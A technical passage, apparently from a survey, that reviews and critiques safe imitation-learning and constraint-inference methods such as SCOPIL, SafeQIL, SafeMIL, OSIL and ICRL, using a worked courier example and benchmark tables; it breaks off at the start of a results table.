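SCOPIL therefore limits the divergence in the direction that allows the agent to leave the demonstrator's support. In the ring-road courier example, with $\delta=0.1$ and no entropy term, an agent that takes the fast route with probability $v$ earns $5+5v$, and the constraint requires $-\log(1-v)\le0.1$. The best choice is $v\approx0.095$, which gives a reward of 5.48 and a cost of 0.38, and the multiplier settles at about 4.5. The agent uses its whole divergence allowance on crossing the square. Papadopoulos and Vouros also derive their objective from a probabilistic model of optimal behaviour. This gives an average over the agent's own actions,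 which would penalise leaving the support, but they approximate it with the direction that can be computed.

The test of SCOPIL used Marble Maze, a simulated game in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole. The agent chooses among nine tilts and has 200 time steps. In the simple version, the ball must stay above a line and out of a circle. A harder version has seven circles and two lines. The third version uses the simple board, but the demonstrator passes the circle on both sides. The demonstrator recorded 40 games for each version and could freeze the game to make recording easier. Ten agents trained from different random starts then played 40 games each from the recorded starting positions.

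On the simple board, SCOPIL averaged 0.087 violations per game, compared with 1.54 for a constraint-inference method and 1.99 for SAC trained on reward alone. Their rewards were −13.46, −11.88 and −11.31, respectively. SAC finished in about three fewer steps than SCOPIL. The next table compares SCOPIL with the demonstrator.

| Version | Demonstrator: reward, steps | SCOPIL: reward, steps | SCOPIL's violations per game |
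|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −4.50, 21.25 | −13.46, 19.83 | 0.087 |
| Multiple constraints | −20.85, 30.10 | −21.84, 31.41 | 1.71 |
| Two modes | −18.30, 26.67 | −16.16, 24.95 | 0.025 |

The demonstrator had a small constraint cost because one starting position in each of the first and third versions already broke a rule, as did two in the second. In the two-modes version, SCOPIL averaged 0.025 violations per game, or one in 40 games, which was probably the unavoidable one. With multiple constraints, SCOPIL had about 34 times as many violations as the demonstrator.

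Papadopoulos and Vouros claim that their objective ensures a return at least as high as the demonstrator's. They base this on the policy-difference bound from Constrained Policy Optimization, but that bound only limits how far apart two returns can be, so the learned policy's return could still be lower. A better argument is that the demonstrator's own policy has zero divergence, so it is one of the candidates. The best candidate therefore cannot do worse than the demonstrator, apart from the effect of the entropy bonus, but training may fail to find that candidate.

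By the printed figures, the claim holds only in the two-modes version. But the demonstrator's −4.50 in the simple version can't be right, at least not on the same scale. The rewards are rescaled so that reaching the hole gives 0 and running out of time gives −1, which puts every other step between −0.73 and −0.67. A demonstrator who takes 21.25 steps on average cannot score above about −13.5, so SCOPIL's −13.46 matches or beats it. With multiple constraints, SCOPIL falls short by 0.99, well within its standard deviation of 2.76. The experiments are therefore compatible with the claim, but a return equal to the demonstrator's is little evidence of safety when violations are 34 times as frequent.

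Variants of SCOPIL show that copying the demonstrator more closely can hurt performance from new starting positions. Removing entropy from the constraint reduced violations on the simple board to 0.035 per game, but from new starting positions the agents moved the ball to the upper right of the board and didn't reach the hole, though they committed no violations. Full SCOPIL still produced fairly effective paths from new positions, with more violations than from the original ones. Fixing the multiplier at 1.05 led to 0.148 violations. Full SCOPIL averaged fewer, but the spread between runs was about as large as the averages, so the benefit of learning the multiplier is uncertain.

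### Demonstrators who incur some cost

If the demonstrator incurs cost, perfect copying reproduces that cost and imperfect copying may increase it. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2024) studies an agent that observes the cost but not the reward, the reverse of learning under a hidden constraint. A delivery vehicle, for instance, may have a battery sensor but no specified minimum charge. The paper uses the demonstrator's average cost as the limit and presents three ways to add that limit to adversarial imitation.

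The first, CCIL, is an ordinary Lagrangian method in which the discriminator supplies the reward. The second, MALM, also adjusts the multiplier on a held-out 30 per cent of each batch, by reducing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A_R-\lambda c)^2\big],$$

where $A_R$ is the advantage of an action in the discriminator's reward. If each step costs 0 or 1, this is lowest when λ equals the average advantage of the costly steps, which is the price that cancels the benefit of a typical violation. The third, CVAG, has no multiplier. It improves imitation while the agent is within the limit and ignores imitation to reduce cost while the agent is over it.

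Shao and colleagues tested these methods on twelve tasks, with ten recorded trajectories per task. The demonstrators were agents trained by constrained reinforcement learning, and some incurred high costs. The table covers the six navigation and button tasks, including two with a four-legged robot named Doggo. Each entry gives the demonstrator's reward and cost, then the percentage of that reward the agent recovered and how much its cost exceeded the demonstrator's.

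| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | GAIL | CCIL | MALM | CVAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.77, 51.1 | 81%, 0 | 95%, 7.32 | 94%, 9.58 | 95%, 0 | 87%, 0 |
| PointButton1 | 18.56, 93.5 | 70%, 5.19 | 73%, 15.41 | 70%, 5.15 | 73%, 0.87 | 56%, 1.64 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.73, 45.2 | 54%, 0 | 74%, 20.55 | 76%, 1.54 | 67%, 0 | 61%, 0 |
| CarButton1 | 11.84, 196.6 | 57%, 0.07 | 61%, 18.01 | 58%, 1.32 | 52%, 13.29 | 42%, 0 |
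| DoggoGoal1 | 4.62, 57.9 | 28%, 1.69 | 45%, 14.97 | 36%, 0 | 29%, 0 | 33%, 1.95 |
| DoggoButton1 | 3.32, 181.7 | 35%, 0 | 41%, 11.73 | 35%, 0 | 30%, 0 | 6%, 0 |

An agent that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure also matches its cost, but GAIL exceeded the demonstrator's cost on all twelve tasks. The excess was largest on HalfCheetah, a running robot penalised for large movements, where GAIL recovered 95 per cent of the reward but exceeded the demonstrator's cost of 547.5 by 392. MALM recovered 81 per cent of the reward on that task without exceeding the demonstrator's cost. Across the twelve tasks, MALM stayed within the limit on six, CVAG on seven and CCIL on five.

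Shao and colleagues consider MALM the best overall, partly because of a combined score that subtracts a penalty for excess cost from the recovered reward. That score is unreliable because the printed values do not match the printed formula. For cloning on HalfCheetah, the formula gives about −0.16, but the table lists −6.16. The separate reward and cost figures still support MALM on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and HalfCheetah, but not on CarButton1, where CVAG is the only one of the three within the cost limit.

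If the demonstrator had zero cost, all three methods would have a limit of zero. CCIL's multiplier could then only rise, and CVAG would work on imitation only after a batch with no violations. A demonstrator with a cost of 50 gives these methods slack, but it also permits 50 units of cost.

### Separating costly from safe recordings

A large archive of driving data will contain both careful and careless drivers, often without labels. The archive's support then includes costly pairs, so staying inside it no longer prevents cost. Someone may still be able to identify a few bad examples, such as trips that ended in an accident. Returaj Burnwal, Nirav Bhatt and Balaraman Ravindran developed two methods for this situation. Both learn only from recordings, without access to rewards or costs.

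The first, from *SafeMIL* by Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, compares groups of recordings. It draws one group of $K$ trajectories from the known bad set and another from the mixed archive, then trains a cost function $\hat c(s,a)$, with values between 0 and 1, so that the bad group has the higher average total. Leaving the depot appears in every courier's recordings, so it doesn't help tell the groups apart. Riding through the square is more common in the bad group, so its estimated cost rises.

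Groups work better than single recordings because a trajectory from the archive may itself be bad. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the archive is safe, a group of $K$ contains at least one safe trajectory with probability

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, this probability is 20 per cent for a single trajectory and 83 per cent for a group of eight. If all bad trajectories have similar costs, it is also the probability that the bad group is the more costly one. On a swimming robot with a speed limit, the agent's cost fell as the group size rose from 1 towards 128 and then levelled off.

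The policy then clones the whole archive, but each trajectory counts with the weight

$$w=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

so recordings with a high estimated cost have little influence when $\beta$ is small. If half the archive is safe and the weights are perfect, the agent copies the safe half twice as often as it appears in the archive. The ratio bound would allow the agent twice the archive's cost, but the actual cost would be zero, because the weights remove the costly pairs.

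Burnwal and colleagues used 50 bad trajectories and 200 mixed ones on each of six tasks, three with speed limits and three navigation tasks for the Point robot. The longer version of *SafeMIL* (2025) defines bad trajectories as the top quarter by cost and safe ones as the bottom quarter, all with above-average reward, using a threshold of 50 per cent. Leaving out the middle half makes the two kinds easier to separate than in a real archive. SafeMIL had a lower cost than every comparison method on the speed-limit tasks and on PointGoal1. On PointCircle2, T-REX, an older method that learns a reward from ranked trajectories, was safer than SafeMIL.

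Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, drop the assumption that recordings are either safe or costly. The archive now contains high-reward trajectories with any level of cost. They again learn a cost function by requiring bad trajectories to score higher, and also train the network to represent nearby steps of a trajectory in a similar way. A cost critic then predicts the future total of this estimated cost, and the policy minimises

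$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\hat c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big],$$

where $Q_{\hat c}$ is the critic's prediction at the start of an episode. The weight $\alpha$ grows when the policy's first actions look more costly than those in the archive. SafeMIL can only give a recording more or less weight, whereas OSIL can also steer the policy away from a costly action within a recording that is otherwise worth copying.

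The reward half of this objective has a guarantee. If $\pi_U$ is the policy that produced the archive and no action's reward advantage exceeds $\epsilon$ in size, then

$$J_R(\pi)\ge J_R(\pi_U)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\max_s D_{KL}\big(\pi_U(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)}.$$

With $\epsilon=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest divergence of 0.01, the agent could still lose 20 units of reward. The algorithm also minimises the average divergence over the recordings instead of the maximum over all states. The longer version of *OSIL* (2026) justifies this only for archives that cover the states well. The training data don't include the true cost, so there is no matching guarantee for cost.

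On the same six tasks, OSIL was about as safe as an agent trained on the archive with the true rewards and costs. Its cost rose on PointCircle2 as the number of bad examples fell from 50 to 5, since fewer examples cover fewer of the ways to go wrong. Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL does nearly 2.8 times better than the best alternative on average, and that SafeMIL's median result is 3.7 times better. They did not test the two methods against each other. Both studies measure cost as the difference from an agent that sees the true costs. If the multiples are ratios of that difference, they can make the improvement look larger than it is. With a reference cost of 20, agents with costs of 22 and 31 differ by a factor of 5.5 on that measure, although the second agent's cost is only 41 per cent higher.

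Bad examples give direct evidence about where the cost lies, which a zero-cost demonstrator cannot. But the learned cost penalizes anything more common in the bad examples. If the couriers who cross the square also tend to set off early, it will penalize early starts too.

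## Learning from safe demonstrations when costs are hidden

A learner that has no bad examples can still use the reward to find evidence of a hidden cost. A courier who rides the ring road every day earns 5, although the corner street would earn 7 and the straight route 10. If the courier is trying to earn as much as possible, something must rule out the other two routes. SafeMIL and OSIL cannot use this argument, because they learn without the reward.

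The argument gives no information about the alley with steps. The alley earns only 3, so a courier would not take it even if free to do so, and the recordings therefore contain no evidence of its cost of 2.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the argument into exact conditions, under an assumption they take from earlier work. Let $A_R$ and $A_C$ be the reward and cost advantages of an action over the demonstrator's usual behaviour. A cost function explains the demonstrations if, in every state,

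- actions that the demonstrator takes have $A_C=0$;
- actions that the demonstrator never takes have $A_C>0$ if $A_R>0$;
- actions that the demonstrator never takes have $A_C\le 0$ if $A_R\le 0$.

The reward advantages are 5 for the fast route, 2 for the middle route and −2 for the alley. Any cost function that meets the conditions must therefore assign a cost to the fast and middle routes and none to the alley. The town's true cost function fails the last condition because it assigns the alley a cost of 2. That condition makes sense as a preference for the least cost that explains the behaviour, but recordings cannot show that it is true.

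### Many explanations for one choice

The ring-road recordings fit several rules equally well: a ban on riding in the square, on cobbles, on left turns out of the depot, or on every street the courier has never used. These rules give the same answer for the fast and middle routes but different answers for a cobbled lane on the far side of town, and the recordings are not enough to tell which rule is right.

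There may also be no rule at all. The courier may be nervous in crowds, may not know about the corner street, or may ride a heavy cargo bike and so could earn only 4 there. A learner that assumes the courier could earn 7 will mistake any of these for a constraint. The SafeQIL recordings have the same problem. On PointGoal1, the gap between the human's reward and the unconstrained agent's comes partly from steering around hazards and partly from the human's inexperience. A learner that attributes the whole gap to a constraint will forbid some fast driving that breaks no rule.

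An early method by Glen Chou and colleagues (2018) identifies possible constraints but has no principled way to rank them. It samples trajectories that have higher reward than the demonstrations. The constraint must then lie somewhere that these trajectories pass through and the demonstrations do not.

### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank possible constraints. They start from a nominal model, which includes the environment and the reward but not the hidden constraint. For example, a nominal model for cars might allow speeds up to 500 km/h, while a particular road has a limit of 100 km/h. A constraint is a set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs, and it can rule out a state, an action or a feature such as "cobbled". The method deletes the forbidden actions, then repeatedly deletes any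 action that is certain to lead to a state with no actions left, until nothing changes.

Scobee and Sastry assume that the demonstrator prefers high rewards but makes random errors. In an environment without randomness, a permitted trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ has the probability

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)},$$

and a forbidden one has probability zero. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted trajectories, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. If every constraint is equally plausible beforehand, the best one is the one that makes the recordings most probable. For the courier with $\beta=1$, the probabilities are as follows.

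| Forbidden routes | Probability of the ring road |
|---|---|
| none | 0.6% |
| fast | 11.7% |
| fast, middle | 88.1% |
| fast, middle, alley | 100% |

The demonstrations' rewards are fixed, so a constraint can raise their probability only by making $Z$ smaller. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without ruling out any demonstration. If the candidate constraints are unrestricted, the best one forbids everything the demonstrator did not do.

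To prevent that, a designer can limit the candidates or charge for each addition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a trade-off between the probability removed and the size of the constraint set, which amounts to

$$\max_C\ P(\text{trajectories that } C \text{ removes})-\alpha|C|.$$

The fast route has 94.6 per cent of the original probability, the middle route 4.7 per cent and the alley 0.09 per cent. If each forbidden route counts as one item and $\alpha=0.01$, the learner forbids the fast and middle routes and allows the alley. With $\alpha=0.1$ it forbids only the fast route, and an agent obeying this constraint rides along the corner street every day, at a cost of 1. But if the learner's map marks the market square as a feature, a single constraint correctly forbids all three routes. The result can therefore depend as much on the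 features available to the learner as on the recordings.

With $n$ state-action pairs there are $2^n$ possible constraint sets, far too many to try. Scobee and Sastry use a greedy search that starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that helps most.

The value of $\beta$ determines how strong the evidence from each recording is. With $\beta=0.1$, a courier under no constraint takes the ring road on 21 per cent of days, so one ring-road delivery is weak evidence of a constraint. Forty in a row would be practically impossible without a constraint, but only if errors are independent, as the model assumes. A courier who takes the ring road every day out of nervousness violates that assumption, and each repetition makes the learner more certain of a constraint that does not exist.

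A single mistake in the demonstrations has the opposite effect. If the courier takes the corner street once in forty days, the learner can no longer forbid it, and the agent may then ride there every day. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that such demonstrations can make the learned constraint less restrictive, and they leave the problem to future work.

Their test on people suggests a partial remedy for clumsiness. They learned the nominal reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space, then looked for a new obstacle in later recordings. Habits that appear in both sets become part of the nominal reward, so the method doesn't mistake them for a constraint. Recording the SafeQIL demonstrator on the level-0 tasks, which have no costs, could do the same.

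### Constraint inference with neural networks

A robot with continuous positions has too many states to list. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same likelihood but replace the list with a neural network. Their method is usually called ICRL, like the field. The network $\zeta(s,a)$ gives a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. A trajectory counts as permitted to the degree $\prod_t\zeta(s_t,a_t)$, and the average log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations is

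$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[R(\tau_i)+\sum_t\log\zeta(s^i_t,a^i_t)\Big]-\log\int e^{R(\tau)}\prod_t\zeta(s_t,a_t)\,d\tau.$$

Differentiating the last term gives an average over the trajectories that the model predicts under the current constraint. The slope is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\zeta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{predicted}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\zeta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

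An update raises $\zeta$ where the demonstrator goes and lowers it where the predicted trajectories go. When the two match, the changes cancel. Since nobody can calculate the prediction exactly, a trained policy stands in for it, and the method alternates between two updates:

1. A constrained reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy for high reward, with the network's current estimate of what is forbidden as its cost.
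2. The program compares that policy's trajectories with the demonstrations and updates the network.

In the courier example, the policy first takes the fast route because there is no constraint yet, so the network lowers $\zeta$ there. The policy moves to the corner street, and the network lowers $\zeta$ there too. The policy then settles on the ring road, which matches the recordings, and the process stops. Nothing in training led the policy to try the alley, so the alley stays permitted. The agent also has to ride through the square before it can learn to avoid it, which matters if training takes place on real streets.

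Papadopoulos and Vouros ran ICRL in several configurations. The one that worked best on PointGoal1 used ten rounds of 50,000 steps. Its cost limit was zero, so the multiplier could not decrease.

They object to judging a whole trajectory by the product of its $\zeta$ values. If a robot takes 1,000 steps and $\zeta=0.999$ at each, the product is only 0.37, so the trajectory looks more forbidden than permitted even though every step is almost certainly permitted. One very doubtful step can bring the product close to zero whatever the robot does next, which leaves it no incentive to recover. But a high reward can outweigh real doubt. Suppose $\zeta=0.5$ at each of the fast route's four steps in the square. The route's weight is $e^{10}/16$, or about 1,377, while the ring road's is $e^5$, or about 148, so the model still predicts the fast route about nine times as often.

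### A distribution over constraints

VICRL, which Guiliang Liu, Yudong Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single one. The letters VI stand for variational inference, a technique that approximates a complicated distribution by the nearest member of a simpler family. The learner starts with a prior, which describes what is plausible before any recordings. It then looks for a distribution $q$ that maximises

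$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim q}\big[\log P(\mathcal D\mid\zeta)\big]-D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

The first term favours constraints that explain the recordings $\mathcal D$, and the second keeps $q$ near the prior where the recordings provide little information. One of the settings Papadopoulos and Vouros tried is a Dirichlet prior with weights 0.9 and 0.1. If those weights stand for "permitted" and "forbidden", each pair's $\zeta$ starts with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.21.

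For the courier, the estimate for the fast route would fall towards 0, while the estimate for the alley would stay near 0.9 with a wide spread. ICRL might also give the alley 0.9, but its single number would not show that this was a guess. Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2024) use this uncertainty in a method that lets the designer choose a confidence level, then looks for a constraint that is, with that probability, at least as strict as the true one.

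The spread does not measure doubt about the assumption that the courier wants the highest reward. Forty identical days from a nervous courier would produce a narrow spread around a constraint that does not exist. Also, if one courier avoids the square and another avoids hills, a single constraint cannot describe both, so Guanren Qiao and colleagues (2023) sort the recordings into groups and infer a constraint for each.

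### A learned cost or a corrected reward

During constraint inference, the cost $c$ and its multiplier $\lambda$ always appear as a product, so Adriana Hugessen, Harley Wiltzer and Glen Berseth proposed in 2024 that a learner estimate the product directly as a reward correction $\Delta r=-\lambda c$. The learner then trains an ordinary policy on $r+\Delta r$, without a limit or a separate multiplier. They found that the resulting agents were no worse.

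For the courier, a correction of −3 per step in the square reduces the fast route from 10 to −2 and the middle route from 7 to 4, so the ring road, at 5, becomes the best choice. If the firm then pays more for quick deliveries and the middle route earns 9, that route is worth 6 after the correction. This is more than the ring road's 5, so the agent rides through the square. A learned cost with a limit of zero would still forbid the middle route, whatever its reward.

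Yue and colleagues study this difference formally. They first compare how much data each approach needs when the learner has to estimate the environment's transitions and the demonstrator's policy by sampling. Ignoring constants, their bound for a learned cost is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. The learner needs the extra data to determine whether each neglected action would have earned more than the demonstrator's. The bound therefore grows as the smallest such difference shrinks, because a street that earns 5.01 is hard to tell from one that earns 4.99. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that a learned cost needs 10,000 times as much data.

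The learned cost has an advantage over a correction when the environment changes. With a limit of zero, it keeps the agent away from every action that earns more reward than the demonstrator's behaviour in both the old and new environments. The agent may still take an action that earns more only in the new one. For example, if the town replaces the alley's steps with a ramp and the alley now earns 8, the agent will use it, because the old recordings gave the learner no reason to put a cost there. With a limit above zero, the guarantee no longer holds, although Yue and colleagues argue that a learned cost still withstands changes in reward better than a correction does.

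The main experiment used four small grid worlds in which an agent walked to a goal past forbidden squares. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 during learning and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new environments, and the chance of a random move rose from 5 to 10 per cent. The reward corrections were quicker to learn but led to unsafe policies in the new environments. With the learned costs, the agents' cost approached zero and their reward approached the expert's. The test favours the learned costs, because a reward of 15 easily outweighs a penalty sized for a reward of 1. A designer who knew about the new reward could have scaled up the correction by the same factor.

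A transferred constraint should also leave good routes open. Yue and colleagues bound the loss of reward when the old and new transitions are similar and the learned cost is accurate. Their proof assumes that every policy visits every permitted state with at least some minimum frequency. This assumption fails in the courier's town, where a courier can ride the ring road forever without entering a particular side street.

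### Constraints from comparisons

Annotators can supply the evidence that demonstrations lack. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), people compare pairs of trajectories and also label each one safe or unsafe. They can label a route safe even if no demonstrator has taken it, which would distinguish a forbidden street from one that the courier merely disliked.

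The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the estimated cost of a trajectory, the probability that an annotator prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A safety label works as a comparison between the labeled trajectory and an imaginary one exactly at the limit, whose estimated cost $\hat C$ is 0. Safe trajectories should therefore have a $\hat C$ of 0 or less, and the policy must keep its average $\hat C$ at or below 0.

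Li and colleagues point out that a model can rank and label every trajectory correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose that nine deliveries in ten have no cost, the tenth causes a pile-up with a cost of 40, and the limit on the average is 2. The true average is 4, so the policy breaks the limit. A model that gives each safe delivery −1 and the pile-up +1 ranks and labels them all correctly, but its average is −0.8, so the policy appears to meet the limit. Li and colleagues argue that such underestimates are typical, because one violation often leads to others, which gives true costs a long upper tail, whereas the Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a symmetric distribution.

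Their repair is a dead zone of width $\delta$ above the limit. For an unsafe trajectory, the loss changes from $-\log\sigma(\hat C)$ to

$$-\log\sigma(\hat C-\delta),$$

which keeps pushing the estimate upwards until it is well above $\delta$. With $\delta=10$, the pile-up might end up at 11. The average is then 0.2, and the policy fails, as it should. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives every unsafe trajectory a higher estimate than the original loss does after the same number of training steps. This does not make the estimates correct, since a $\delta$ that is too large will rule out policies that meet the true limit.

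Li and colleagues also reward the model for spreading out its cost estimates, because a nearly flat cost function gives the policy little guidance. To reduce the work for annotators, they train the model first on existing comparisons and collect new ones only while the policy trains. They report better safety and reward than the methods they compared. Somebody must still be able to recognise a violation on sight, which is a stronger requirement than being able to perform the task safely.

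### How SafeQIL works

Papadopoulos and Vouros's SafeQIL modifies SAC without inferring a constraint. SAC's critic $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy favours actions with a high $Q$. SafeQIL estimates how closely each state resembles the demonstrations and, in states that don't resemble them, changes the targets that the critic learns to predict.

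A discriminator $\phi(s)$ estimates the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. It trains on equal batches of recorded states and states from the agent's own practice. For a practice step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the critic has three losses:

$$L_{\text{SAC}}=\big(Q(s,a)-[\,r+\gamma(Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s'))]\big)^2,$$

$$L_{\text{penalty}}=\big(Q(s,a)-[\log\phi(s)+\gamma\,Q(s',a')]\big)^2,$$

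$$L_{\text{ceiling}}=\big(\max\{Q(s,a),U(s)\}-U(s)\big)^2.$$

The first is the ordinary SAC loss, with $a'$ drawn from the current policy. The penalty loss replaces the reward with $\log\phi(s)$, which is 0 for a state that certainly belongs to the demonstrations and falls without limit as $\phi$ approaches 0. The ceiling loss is zero unless $Q$ exceeds

$$U(s)=r^*+\gamma\,Q(s'^*,a'^*),$$

where the stars mark the reward, next state and next action of the recorded step whose state is closest to $s$. The discriminator sets the weights:

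$$\phi(s)\,L_{\text{SAC}}+(1-\phi(s))\,\big(L_{\text{penalty}}+L_{\text{ceiling}}\big).$$

A fourth loss applies to an equal number of recorded steps. It has the same form as the SAC loss but uses the demonstrator's own next action and no entropy term, and it trains the critic to estimate the value of the demonstrator's behaviour. To compute the targets for all these losses, SafeQIL uses the lower prediction of two slowly updated copies of the critic, a standard precaution against overestimation.

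Leaving out the ceiling and the entropy term, the first two losses together are lowest when the critic treats each step as if it earned

$$\phi(s)\,r+(1-\phi(s))\log\phi(s).$$

For a step with a reward of 1, this gives the following values.

| $\phi(s)$ | Effective reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | −1.97 |
| 0.01 | −4.55 |

A courier who strays into an unfamiliar street keeps losing value until the surroundings look familiar again, and so has an incentive to return to the ring road. A product over the whole trajectory provides no such incentive.

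If the agent imitated the demonstrator perfectly and trained only on its latest practice, the discriminator's score $\phi$ would be 0.5 everywhere, and even a safe state would lose most of its reward. SafeQIL reduces this problem by keeping all of the agent's million practice steps. The discriminator therefore still compares the demonstrations with the agent's clumsy early driving, so demonstrated states can score above 0.5.

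The ceiling matters most where the penalty is weak. Suppose the corner street is a single unfamiliar step with $\phi=0.5$, and the whole reward of 7 comes afterwards, at the customer's door, a familiar place. With no discounting, the step is worth $7+0.5\log 0.5$, or about 6.65. If the closest recorded step on the ring road has a value of 5, the ceiling lowers this only to 6.10, because it is one loss among several, and the agent still prefers the corner street. With $\phi=0.1$, the penalty alone reduces the value to 4.93, and the agent prefers the ring road. How well SafeQIL works depends heavily on how sharply the discriminator separates the two streets.

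The published formula for finding the closest recorded state appears to contain a mistake. It picks the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers and is 1 when they point in the same direction. Taken literally, the formula would set a robot's ceiling from the recorded state least like its own, although the paper's text calls for the closest. Presumably it should maximise the similarity. Even then, it would ignore size, so two sets of sensor readings would count as identical if one were double the other. Papadopoulos and Vouros list the simple search among the method's limitations.

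### The theorem behind the ceiling

Papadopoulos and Vouros justify the ceiling with a theorem about a simpler version of the problem. Each state has a binary label, safe or unsafe. A safe state gives the task reward, and an unsafe one gives only a penalty of 0 or less. For any policy $\pi$ and any pair $(s,a)$ outside the demonstrator's support, the theorem states that

$$Q^\pi(s,a)\le\min_{(s_d,a_d)\in\,\mathrm{supp}(\pi_H)}Q^{\pi_H}(s_d,a_d),$$

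where the $s_d$ are the closest demonstrated states that the agent can reach later.

The proof compares the agent's and the demonstrator's rewards step by step. Outside the support, the agent receives at most 0, while the demonstrator still receives the task reward, which the proof assumes is never negative, so the agent falls behind at every such step. Inside the support, according to the proof, no policy can do better than the demonstrator, so the agent never catches up.

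The comparison outside the support needs a binary label because that label removes the task reward there completely. With $\phi=0.5$ and a task reward of 10, an unfamiliar step has an effective reward of about 4.65, which can easily exceed the reward of a demonstrated step. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that the inequality may fail when the label is a probability. Since SafeQIL uses a probability, the theorem motivates the ceiling loss but does not guarantee that the trained critic will satisfy the inequality.

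The claim about steps inside the support is stated without an argument, and it is false in general. For example, an agent that always rides the ring road clockwise earns more than a courier who alternates directions. The claim requires the demonstrator to be optimal among policies that stay inside the support.

The inequality can also fail if the minimum is taken over all demonstrated states. Suppose each of five steps on the ring road gives a reward of 1, so the demonstrated values are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. An agent that starts in an unfamiliar yard, incurs a penalty of 0.1 and then follows the whole route gets a total of 4.9. This is below the value of the first demonstrated state it reaches, but well above the lowest value on the route. If the demonstrator is optimal inside the support, the inequality does hold for the first demonstrated state the agent enters, because the agent receives only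 penalties before reaching it.

A designer can satisfy the assumption that task rewards are never negative by adding a constant to every reward, but this can change which policy is best. The agent receives the task reward only in safe states, so the constant becomes a bonus for staying in them. In an ordinary task with episodes of fixed length, adding the constant would not change the best policy. In Safety-Gymnasium, a robot that backs away from its goal gets a negative reward, so the assumption fails there unless someone adds such a constant.

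### Too permissive or too strict

Constraint inference treats reward that the demonstrator passed up as evidence of a constraint, while SafeQIL penalises anything unfamiliar, whatever its reward. Two routes that the courier has never used show how this changes their mistakes. A back lane has a reward of 4 and a canal path has a reward of 8, both at no cost. The table assumes that constraint inference finds the smallest set of forbidden routes that explains the recordings, and that SafeQIL's discriminator classifies only the ring road as familiar.

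| Route | Reward | True cost | Constraint inference | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | forbids | penalises |
| Middle | 7 | 1 | forbids | penalises |
| Alley | 3 | 2 | allows | penalises |
| Back lane | 4 | 0 | allows | penalises |
| Canal path | 8 | 0 | forbids | penalises |

Constraint inference is too permissive about the alley, and SafeQIL is too strict about the back lane. Both reject the canal path, the best safe route in town, because the courier's recordings look the same whether the path is forbidden or the courier doesn't know about it. A label from an annotator could show whether the path is forbidden.

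SafeQIL is the safer choice as long as the ring road stays open. If roadworks close it, every remaining route is unfamiliar. If the discriminator rates them all as equally unfamiliar, their penalties are similar, and SafeQIL takes the straight route because it has the highest reward, even though it also has the highest cost. An agent with the inferred constraint would take the back lane.

Neural networks make this contrast less sharp. A constraint network can classify harmless states as forbidden because they are near a forbidden one, and a discriminator can classify hazardous states as similar to the demonstrated ones. SafeQIL's agents still incurred cost on all four test tasks.

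The cost was also less hidden in those tests than it would be in practice, because Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned every method to better balance reward and measured cost. For SafeQIL, they adjusted a setting that controls how abruptly the discriminator's output can change from one state to the next, which they found to be the most critical setting. They used the cost to choose it, even though the learning updates never used the cost. A designer who could not measure violations would have to choose the setting another way, for example by asking people to judge a few of the trained agent's episodes.

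## How close trained agents come to the human

SafeQIL's agents still incurred constraint cost on every test task, as did agents trained by the other methods Papadopoulos and Vouros tested. All methods learned from the same 40 human recordings per task. Each method trained three agents from different random starts, and each agent drove 40 test episodes.

SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL trained for one million steps and VICRL for three million. ICRL had two configurations, a short one of 500,000 steps and a long one of three million steps that used VICRL's settings.

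### Results on the four tasks

Each entry gives the average reward and then the average cost, with the standard deviation across the three agents.

| Method | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
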